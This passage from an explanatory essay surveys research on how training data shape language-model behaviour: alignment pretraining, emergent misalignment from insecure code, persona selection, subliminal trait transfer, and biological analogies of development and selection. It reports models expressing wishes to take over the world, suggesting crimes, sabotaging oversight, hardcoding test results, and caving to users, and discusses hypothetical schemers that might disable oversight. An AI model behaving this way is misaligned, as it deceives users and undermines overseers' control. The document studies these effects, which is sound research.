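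Some of the copied sentences are center-embedded, meaning that a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". In others, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each version of the data. All 50 failed to learn the correct rule when the data had no center-embedded sentences, but most learned it when every copied sentence was center-embedded. All the networks scored perfectly on new questions that fitted both rules, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

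Their explanation is that a network can predict the verb in the simpler sentences from the word or two before it, but in a center-embedded sentence it has to keep track of which subject belongs to which verb. They saw the same dependence when networks changed verbs from the past tense to the present. With 5% center-embedded sentences, most runs did worse than chance on simple sentences where the nearest noun was misleading. More runs succeeded as the share rose, and at 50% most did.

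The variety of center-embedded sentences also mattered. With fewer than 5 sentence structures among them, networks memorized the structures and could not handle new ones. With 5 to 20, many runs kept switching between rules during training, and with at least 50, networks reliably learned the correct rule. A law about this behavior would therefore need one variable for the share of center-embedded sentences and another for their variety.

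Qin and colleagues changed only the copied sentences and used 50 random seeds, so their results are unusually good evidence that data caused a behavior. But they used networks with at most six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, and they caution that the findings may not hold at larger scale.

### Descriptions of AI in the pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on stories and articles about dangerous AI makes it more likely to act like the AI they describe. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most documents about AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for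 the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, and the team held out the rest to test whether the effect would generalize. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

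| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The amount of synthetic text can't explain the large drop in the last row, because the model in the row above received about as much. The effect of removing text is harder to interpret, because the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including science fiction about hostile machines, and the team replaced it by repeating other documents.

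Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, although it had done worse before this post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to remove.

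The timing of the added documents made a fairly small difference. Post-trained models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time when documents about aligned AI appeared only in the last 1% of base model training, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout.

Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, which was too much for the team to repeat any run with another seed. Ten seeds for each of the four models would take 800,000 hours. The reported error bars cover only differences in prompt wording. Chance differences between training runs could therefore explain the rise from 45% to 51%, though they are much less likely to explain the fall to 9%. The test also covers only stated choices, because the models were not capable enough to be tested on long tasks with tools.

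### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with a program that contained a security flaw. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. The educational control is more informative because it shows that the effect depends on both the insecure code and what the user asked for.

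In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. The team used three seeds for each dataset.

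They also tested whether the effect required safety training. Before fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Training it on wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. The effect also appeared when they trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, so it isn't limited to a single method of fine-tuning.

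Other teams have found the effect in models from several developers, including Google's Gemma 3 and the fully documented Olmo 3.1, but its size varies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave coherent but misaligned answers only 4.48% of the time. This shows that the training had an effect beyond medicine, though the model still answered most questions acceptably.

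### A repertoire of characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, offers a general account of why training on bad code could lead a model to talk of taking over the world. In this account, a base model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds behave in order to predict stories, speeches and forum posts. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Several writers had proposed versions of this idea since 2022, and Marks and colleagues don't claim it as their own.

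For any training example, the account asks what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training makes the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, this works like Bayes' rule:

P(character | prompt, answer) ∝ P(answer | prompt, character) × P(character).

Suppose a model initially gives odds of 999 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful programmer rather than a malicious one. A careful programmer leaves a serious flaw in 2% of programs, and a malicious one in 60%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 30, so three of them raise the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 0.1% to 96%. If a teacher had asked for flawed code to show a class, both characters would provide it about equally often, and the probability would hardly change. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the educational control could prevent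 emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat post-training only as a change in the probabilities of existing characters, because models also learn new things in post-training.

The account also predicts that plain statements about the Assistant should change its behavior. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on sentences stating that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German, without any examples of its replies. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German. Tice and colleagues' main result also fits the account, because documents about well-behaved AI should make a well-behaved Assistant more probable. Marks and colleagues cite that study as evidence that descriptions of bad AI make the finished assistant worse, but the assistant did not get worse when those descriptions appeared throughout pretraining.

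Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that became more active after training on wrong advice. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers named it "toxic persona" because it is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' work on Olmo 3 suggests that such representations form early in pretraining.

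Marks and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence may be biased. Features that a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may mostly find features that support the account.

### Rival predictions

Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches on an evil character. Before any harmful training, they measured how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity. After training, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead used a system prompt to make the models act evil, harm was almost unrelated to distance on average. Presenting the same harmful content as code rather than advice reduced its effect by an average of 52.5%. The evil-character explanation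 doesn't obviously predict this, since bad medical advice should suggest the same sort of adviser in either format.

The evidence against personas is weaker than the evidence that distance matters. In Olmo, the system prompt produced nearly the same correlation as fine-tuning (−0.66 and −0.65). The correlations also use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts. A model might also adopt a harmful character more readily in conversations that resemble its training, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

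*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that an assistant can pick up a harmful habit from characters in the stories it is trained on. This presents a different difficulty, because by the reasoning about educational code, a villain story written on request should be only weak evidence of the assistant's own character, since the assistant is just being helpful. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice, including 100 in which the adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful suggestions. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with a rude user was 0.9%. In later experiments, assistants copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones. These results suggest that models do represent the assistant as similar to certain people, but that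 the assistant can pick up a habit from them even when it isn't the one speaking.

Some rival views hold that a network contains more than the Assistant character. One is that the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, so it might stop playing the part in an unfamiliar situation. An intermediate view is that post-training can teach the network to choose among characters. A company that rewarded time spent in conversation might then get a network that switches characters whenever a user loses interest, even though none of the characters wants to keep the user there. Someone who studied only the Assistant's personality would not predict either behavior.

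One experiment shows that post-training can affect more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a harmless task (heads) and a very harmful one (tails). It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, its base model gave the two outcomes roughly even odds. This result counts against the view that a post-trained model still predicts text neutrally. They show that several of the other views can explain it.

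A LessWrong commenter contrasted *the persona selection model* with the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, in which heavy reinforcement learning gradually distorts the existing character rather than replacing it. Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training could make their account less useful. They report no sign of this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they base this on impression rather than measurement. The account would be easier to test if its supporters predicted which character a new dataset would select and how much the model's answers would change.

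### Traits that pass through numbers

The persona account explains how training data can suggest a character, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the data don't seem to suggest anything. In the method described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model told to love cats writes number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model fine-tuned on these numbers may name the cat as its favorite animal, although the data never mention cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

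It worked mainly when the student and teacher had the same base model, and they had a mathematical explanation for this. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount *d*. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

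*d*ᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η|*Jd*|²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any text, even numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the argument no longer applies. It also applies only loosely to a teacher that gets its love of cats from a prompt, because a prompt doesn't change any weights.

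If the restriction were strict, this regularity would hold only within a lineage. Some later experiments support a strict restriction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Olmo and Qwen in either direction. Qwen students trained on an Olmo teacher's numbers named the cat 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that was good at it and had the same base model. But a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as a control's 9.3%.

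Other experiments found transfer between models with different starting weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer between base models doesn't require the same starting weights, data order, text collection, size or architecture. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that transfer requires the same starting weights unless training on similar data naturally gives the models similar internal structures. These exceptions could mean that training sometimes gives models such similar structures.

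The effect therefore seems strong within a lineage and usually weak or absent outside it, at least when the training data are numbers. Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language. For example, Olmo 3 became more likely to give in to users after preference training on answers from Qwen models.

### From experiments to full training

In a commercial training run, a cause isolated in an experiment acts alongside a great deal of other data. Wang and colleagues found that how misaligned a model became depended on the proportion of wrong answers in its data, and that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely removed the effect of insecure code. A small amount of bad code in a large, otherwise good dataset might therefore have no visible effect. But the 100 harmful stories were only 1.7% of their dataset, so a small share can be enough when the behavior has a specific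 trigger.

More realistic training has given mixed results. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. But Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which emergent misalignment arose in realistic post-training.

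Effects from different stages may not combine simply either. Tice and colleagues tried using documents about aligned AI to protect models against emergent misalignment, but it didn't work. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The direction of an effect is probably more likely to carry over than its size, but even the direction changed between their base models and assistants.

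### Writing about AI as training data

Pretraining text includes news, research and fiction about AI, so what people write about today's models can affect later ones. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they consider it extremely unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged the model to give this answer. They also think that information about earlier chatbots already influences how current ones behave.

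Published findings can prompt developers to fix the next version, but they can also affect later models directly by becoming part of their training data. A base model trained on reports that an assistant flatters users may learn that assistants flatter people, even if no developer intended this. Reports about one company's assistant can reach every developer who collects web text, which could make unrelated models more alike. However, bad publicity may not make later assistants worse. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, extra documents about misaligned AI raised misaligned choices in the base model only slightly, and the finished assistant was no worse than the one trained on ordinary text. Researchers could test the effect of such reports by pretraining models with and without them.

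"Next-token prediction on web text" describes a cause of model behavior that changes as the web changes. A developer who repeats a 2022 recipe with newly collected text will train on many more conversations with chatbots and many more articles about them. If the new model behaves differently, the new text may be the only reason. To find out, researchers need to keep the old text and run the old recipe on both collections.

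## Explanation by development and by selection

A theory of training could be stated without equations. Darwin published his theory of evolution without any, and biologists still use it to explain why organisms have the traits they do. Some researchers hope to explain language models similarly, using two kinds of explanation from biology: development (the stages an individual goes through) and selection (the process that makes some traits more common than others).

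### How a trait works and why it exists

In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) described biology as two largely separate fields. Functional biologists ask "How?" and evolutionary biologists ask "Why?" Mayr's example was a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of August 25. The proximate cause, or immediate trigger, of such a flight may be a drop in temperature or a change in day length. The ultimate cause lies in the history of the species. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so natural selection favored birds whose genes made them respond to such signals by migrating.

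Naomi Saphra makes the same distinction for language models. She told Quanta Magazine that most researchers who look inside models want to know how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. For example, a researcher might find a neuron that becomes active just before a model writes French and show that raising its activity produces more French. This helps explain how the model writes French, but not why the neuron developed or whether another training run would produce one too.

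Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a 1973 Nobel Prize for founding the study of animal behavior, divided the subject further into questions about a behavior's mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed using these questions to study AI systems. Function needs some reinterpretation for machines, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Machine Behavior* describes it in terms of consequences that make particular machines more or less common.

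Olmo 3 7B's habit of giving up correct answers when a user objects shows what the answers might look like.

- **Mechanism.** The objection lowers the probability of the original answer relative to the alternatives until the model switches. A full answer would identify the parts of the network responsible.
- **Development.** The habit grew mainly during DPO.
- **Function.** A developer might keep an agreeable model because users like it. But Olmo 3's preference data contained almost no objections and slightly disfavored agreement, so the habit may be a side effect with no function.
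- **Evolutionary history.** Many of the preferred answers came from Qwen3-32B, which gives way far more often than the model that wrote the rejected ones. The history therefore continues into another company's training, which outsiders know much less about.

A plausible explanation of a behavior's function can easily be wrong. Someone who knew only that Olmo 3 gave way more often after preference training might have wrongly concluded that the ratings rewarded agreement. Saphra warns against such "just-so stories" in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her example is the old European belief that a bird fed a cuckoo chick eagerly because it felt honored to find the cuckoo's egg in its nest.

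### Order, dependence and leftovers

Developmental explanations depend on the order of events. The simplest kind identifies milestones, such as the n-gram phases of pretraining. Trott compares this work to research on how infants learn language, where one milestone may reliably come before another. But an early milestone does not necessarily cause a later one, since both could depend on the amount of text the model has seen.

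Researchers can test whether one milestone causes another by changing when the first occurs. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and others on a model that fills in missing words. An internal structure that tracks grammar appeared suddenly, and the model's grammatical abilities improved soon afterward. The experimenters changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

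Early training can also restrict what happens later. Saphra came to think that an easy start can lock a network into simple solutions. When she worked with informal social media text as a student, it had seemed natural to train a network on orderly newspaper text first. She adds that some early events turn out not to matter, even when researchers expect them to.

Checkpoints can help show whether a model is stuck or just needs more training. Saphra's co-authors had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that they fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. Models in the worse cluster might have reached the better one with more training, so the team looked at several checkpoints. Models near the center of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training continued, but some others moved to the better cluster.

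Saphra's essay lists several relationships between traits that a researcher might miss by studying only a finished model. One structure may depend on an earlier one, as a complex eye depends on cells that sense light. Two abilities may compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, which has lost its original use. Another structure may be a side effect that never had a use.

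Some studies compare a language model's training checkpoints with children of different ages. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn that even closely matching learning curves are only correlations and don't show that the same mechanism produces the change. Children learn by interacting with people and the physical world, while a language model usually learns from a fixed collection of text. The curves might match because harder skills take longer to learn in both cases. Shah and colleagues recommend changing the data, their order or the architecture, then checking whether the learning curve changes as the theory predicts.

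### Neurons that respond to one class

The best-studied example of a possible leftover comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons, called class-selective neurons, respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. Many researchers studied these neurons because they seemed to show how a network recognizes objects.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such neurons. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

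(*m* − *o*)/(*m* + *o*),

where *m* is its average activity for the class it responds to most and *o* is its average activity for the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on the network's average selectivity to the loss, so that training discouraged such neurons from forming.

Lowering selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by more than 2%. In another, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network tested less accurate. The selective neurons that had seemed essential were largely unnecessary and sometimes harmful, which left open why networks develop them.

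*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed a larger image network through 90 passes over its training data. In the early and middle layers, class selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and fell over the next few. It stayed high in the last layers, where the network needs to separate the classes.

The team then applied a penalty 20 times as strong as one that had made little difference. Applying it from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but when they waited until after the first pass, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty. The selective neurons that remain in the early and middle layers therefore seem to be left over from a brief period when they were useful.

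This complicates Saphra's account in Quanta Magazine that preventing these neurons from forming improves performance. Mild suppression helped in one of Leavitt and Morcos's networks, but strong suppression from the start hurt performance in Ranadive and colleagues' experiment. After the team removed the penalty, the network partly recovered, slowly, over more than 20 further passes.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut while the network still behaves almost like a simple linear model. They found that early and late layers represented images in similar ways during this period, as the idea predicts, but they don't know how the neurons help later learning. They also caution that the result may not hold for language networks. The case shows that a structure can matter during a network's training without mattering much to how the finished network works,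 but researchers would still have to look for an example in chat models.

### In the light of gradient descent

The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Saphra adapted this for Quanta Magazine: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Stochastic gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a model's weights during training.

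Saphra's own essay is more cautious than the slogan, which is too strong if taken literally. She accepts that researchers can learn some things from a finished model, such as which neurons respond to a certain property, just as people knew that eyes see before anyone had a theory of evolution. She also says that watching training can't establish a cause without an intervention. She proposes only that researchers who find something in a finished model repeat the analysis on several checkpoints and see whether their explanation still makes sense.

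A theory of this kind would also need to make predictions. Biderman and colleagues' example is the long-tongued moth that Darwin predicted from the shape of an orchid. Darwin assumed that the orchid reproduced, that something had to pollinate it, and that the pollinator had to reach the nectar. From these assumptions he could infer a minimum tongue length without any equation, but not the moth's color or how many there were. The prediction was valuable because nobody had yet seen such a moth and naturalists could look for one.

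The closest parallel for language models may be McCoy and colleagues' prediction that models do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. Darwin's prediction was riskier in one respect, because it would have been wrong if the moth didn't exist, while an effect of almost any size would have fit McCoy and colleagues' theory.

### Updates, runs and products

"Selection" can refer to at least three processes in the making of language models. Gradient updates change the weights within a training run. Developers choose which runs to continue and which models to release. Users choose among the released models, and their choices affect which ones companies keep offering and imitate.

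Suppose a company trains five models in the same way except for the random seed, and they defer to mistaken users 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. If testers prefer the most agreeable model, the company releases the 50% model. An outsider who attributed that rate to the training regime would overestimate the regime's average of 30% by 20 points. Those 20 points come from the company's choice of model, which didn't change any weights.

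Users can have a similar effect by choosing one assistant over another. Suppose two assistants give way 20% and 40% of the time and each handle half of all conversations, so the average rate is 30%. If the more agreeable assistant comes to handle three quarters of conversations, the average rises to 35%, although neither assistant has changed.

Researchers need different evidence for development and selection. Checkpoints can show what happened within a training run, but only the company's records can show which models it discarded and why. Usage data would show the effect of users' choices. Selection can also reduce a trait, as when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that users found too flattering.

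### Predicting motivations from selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to predict what might motivate an advanced AI system. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post by one of them, explains that training keeps or removes "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside the system drives its actions, depending on the actions they produce. Predicting which patterns will drive behavior after release therefore means working out which ones would produce actions during training that cause training to keep them.

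Training could select for several kinds of model. A *fitness-seeker* aims at reward, or at continued influence over the system's behavior, for its own sake. A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and seeks influence as a means to it. A *kludge* has several narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases or telling users what they want to hear.

All three could behave the same way in training. If a coding task rewards any program that passes the tests, each might cheat by writing the expected results into the program. After release, a schemer might try to disable human oversight, while a kludge would be unlikely to carry out such an unfamiliar strategy competently. The post therefore warns against inferring a motivation from cheating alone.

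This makes the theory more useful for listing possibilities than for choosing among them. One test would be to convince a system that it will now earn reward only by admitting when it can't solve a task. A reward-seeking system should stop cheating, while a kludge with a fixed habit might continue. But a schemer might also stop, because earning reward would help it get released, so this test couldn't distinguish it from a fitness-seeker.

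The post acknowledges that the theory leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motivations. The theory also leaves out cultural processes, which explain much of human motivation and could affect AI systems that remember more and communicate with each other. A list of the behaviors that training visibly rewards would also miss side effects such as Olmo 3's habit.

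### A run without a population

Training changes a language model in a way that is more like an individual learning than a species evolving. In natural selection, organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit their traits. A single training run has only one network, which doesn't reproduce. The training program calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the loss and makes that change, rather than trying many versions and discarding the worst.

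The mathematics of the two processes can nevertheless be similar. A blog post by charlesr-w, in *Fruit of Preterition*, compares gradient descent with an equation that geneticists use to predict how selection changes a population's average traits:

change in average traits = *G*β.

Here β describes how strongly selection favors each trait, and the matrix *G* describes how the traits vary together. In a network, let *J* again be the matrix of how each output responds to each weight, and let *r* be the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. One small step of gradient descent changes the outputs by about

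−η*JJ*ᵀ*r*,

where η is the step size. The matrix *JJ*ᵀ plays the part of *G*, and the two are equal if mutations are equally likely in every direction.

The comparison helps explain side effects. Suppose a breeder selects cattle only for size, with a strength of 0.2, and *G* has an entry of 1 for size and 0.5 for size combined with leg length. Size then increases by 0.2, and leg length also increases by 0.1. Similarly, training a network on one kind of prompt can change its answers to another kind, because the same weights produce both. A theory that predicted these links could explain how preference data without objections affect a model's response to objections. However, *J* changes as a network learns, so the equation describes only one small step.

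Inheritance also works differently in models. Mayr considered it unthinkable that an organism could pass on traits it acquired during its life, because that information doesn't get back into the DNA of its reproductive cells. But a developer who fine-tunes a base model starts with everything stored in its weights. Pretraining is therefore development for the base model and part of the ancestry of every assistant built on it. This blurs Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, which some biologists already consider too strict. Niche Construction's *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes* accepts that the two answer different questions but criticizes him for keeping them so far apart.

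Mayr might have rejected the comparison. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that living things always have both kinds of cause, while inanimate matter has only proximate ones. He also defined ultimate causes in terms of natural selection over many thousands of generations, which no language model has undergone. But unlike a rock, a model stores in its weights the results of a long process that favored some responses over others. So it makes sense to ask why training produced a behavior, even if the answer isn't an ultimate cause in Mayr's sense.

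Developers also have foresight, unlike natural selection. They can choose a trait in advance, write examples of it and drop a method they expect to fail. This makes the history of models more like the history of animal breeding or technology than like evolution by natural selection. Some traits exist because a developer wanted them, and the best evidence about those may be the company's plans and records. Selection may better explain traits that nobody planned.

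### Laws and accidents of history

If traits depend on history, there may be few laws about them. Mayr quoted the physicist Max Delbrück, who observed that a physicist new to biology is puzzled to find no "absolute phenomena" there. In 1995, the philosopher John Beatty developed a similar thought into the evolutionary contingency thesis. He argued that some generalizations about living things follow from mathematics, physics or chemistry, and that the distinctively biological ones are not laws of nature because they describe outcomes of evolution that could have been different.

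Mendel's law of segregation, for example, holds because of the way cells divide to form reproductive cells, a process that evolved and could change again. Beatty also had in mind a stronger kind of contingency, in which evolution could reach different outcomes from the same starting conditions and selection pressures.

Elliott Sober replied that a law can include the history among its conditions. If certain conditions led to a regularity, then the statement "whenever these conditions hold, this regularity follows" may be true however evolution happened to go. Kenneth Waters distinguished statements about how common a trait is from statements about what causes what. Evolution may determine how many animals have a certain kind of artery, but the way such an artery responds to pressure can still be a causal regularity. Sandra Mitchell argued that contingency comes in degrees and that even physical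 laws depend on some conditions.

The claim that chat models often abandon correct answers when users object is a contingent generalization in Beatty's sense. It describes the assistants that companies happened to build, and it could become false if those companies changed their methods. Another claim is that DPO makes a model back down more often when the preferred answers come from a model that backs down more often than the source of the rejected answers. This is a causal claim of the kind Waters had in mind, and it could remain true even if every company stopped using DPO.

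A drawback of Sober's reply is that the list of conditions may become very long. If the claim about DPO held only for a particular base model, mix of prompts and learning rate, it could still be true but would apply to very few models.

Beatty's stronger kind of contingency also occurs in training, since runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that follow different rules. Sober's conditional law would then have to give the probability of each outcome. Unlike biologists, who cannot rerun the evolution of mammals, researchers with enough computing power can repeat a training run.

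Some generalizations about models are less contingent than others. The lower bound on hallucinations is a mathematical generalization in Beatty's sense, because it follows from the definitions of calibration and error for any model that meets its assumptions. The order of the n-gram phases is less secure than a theorem, but it held when the architecture and training text changed. Blank and colleagues' result about DPO has held across fewer such changes. Researchers could test how contingent it is by repeating the experiment with much larger models, other base models and pairs of answers from other developers, and recording where the result fails.
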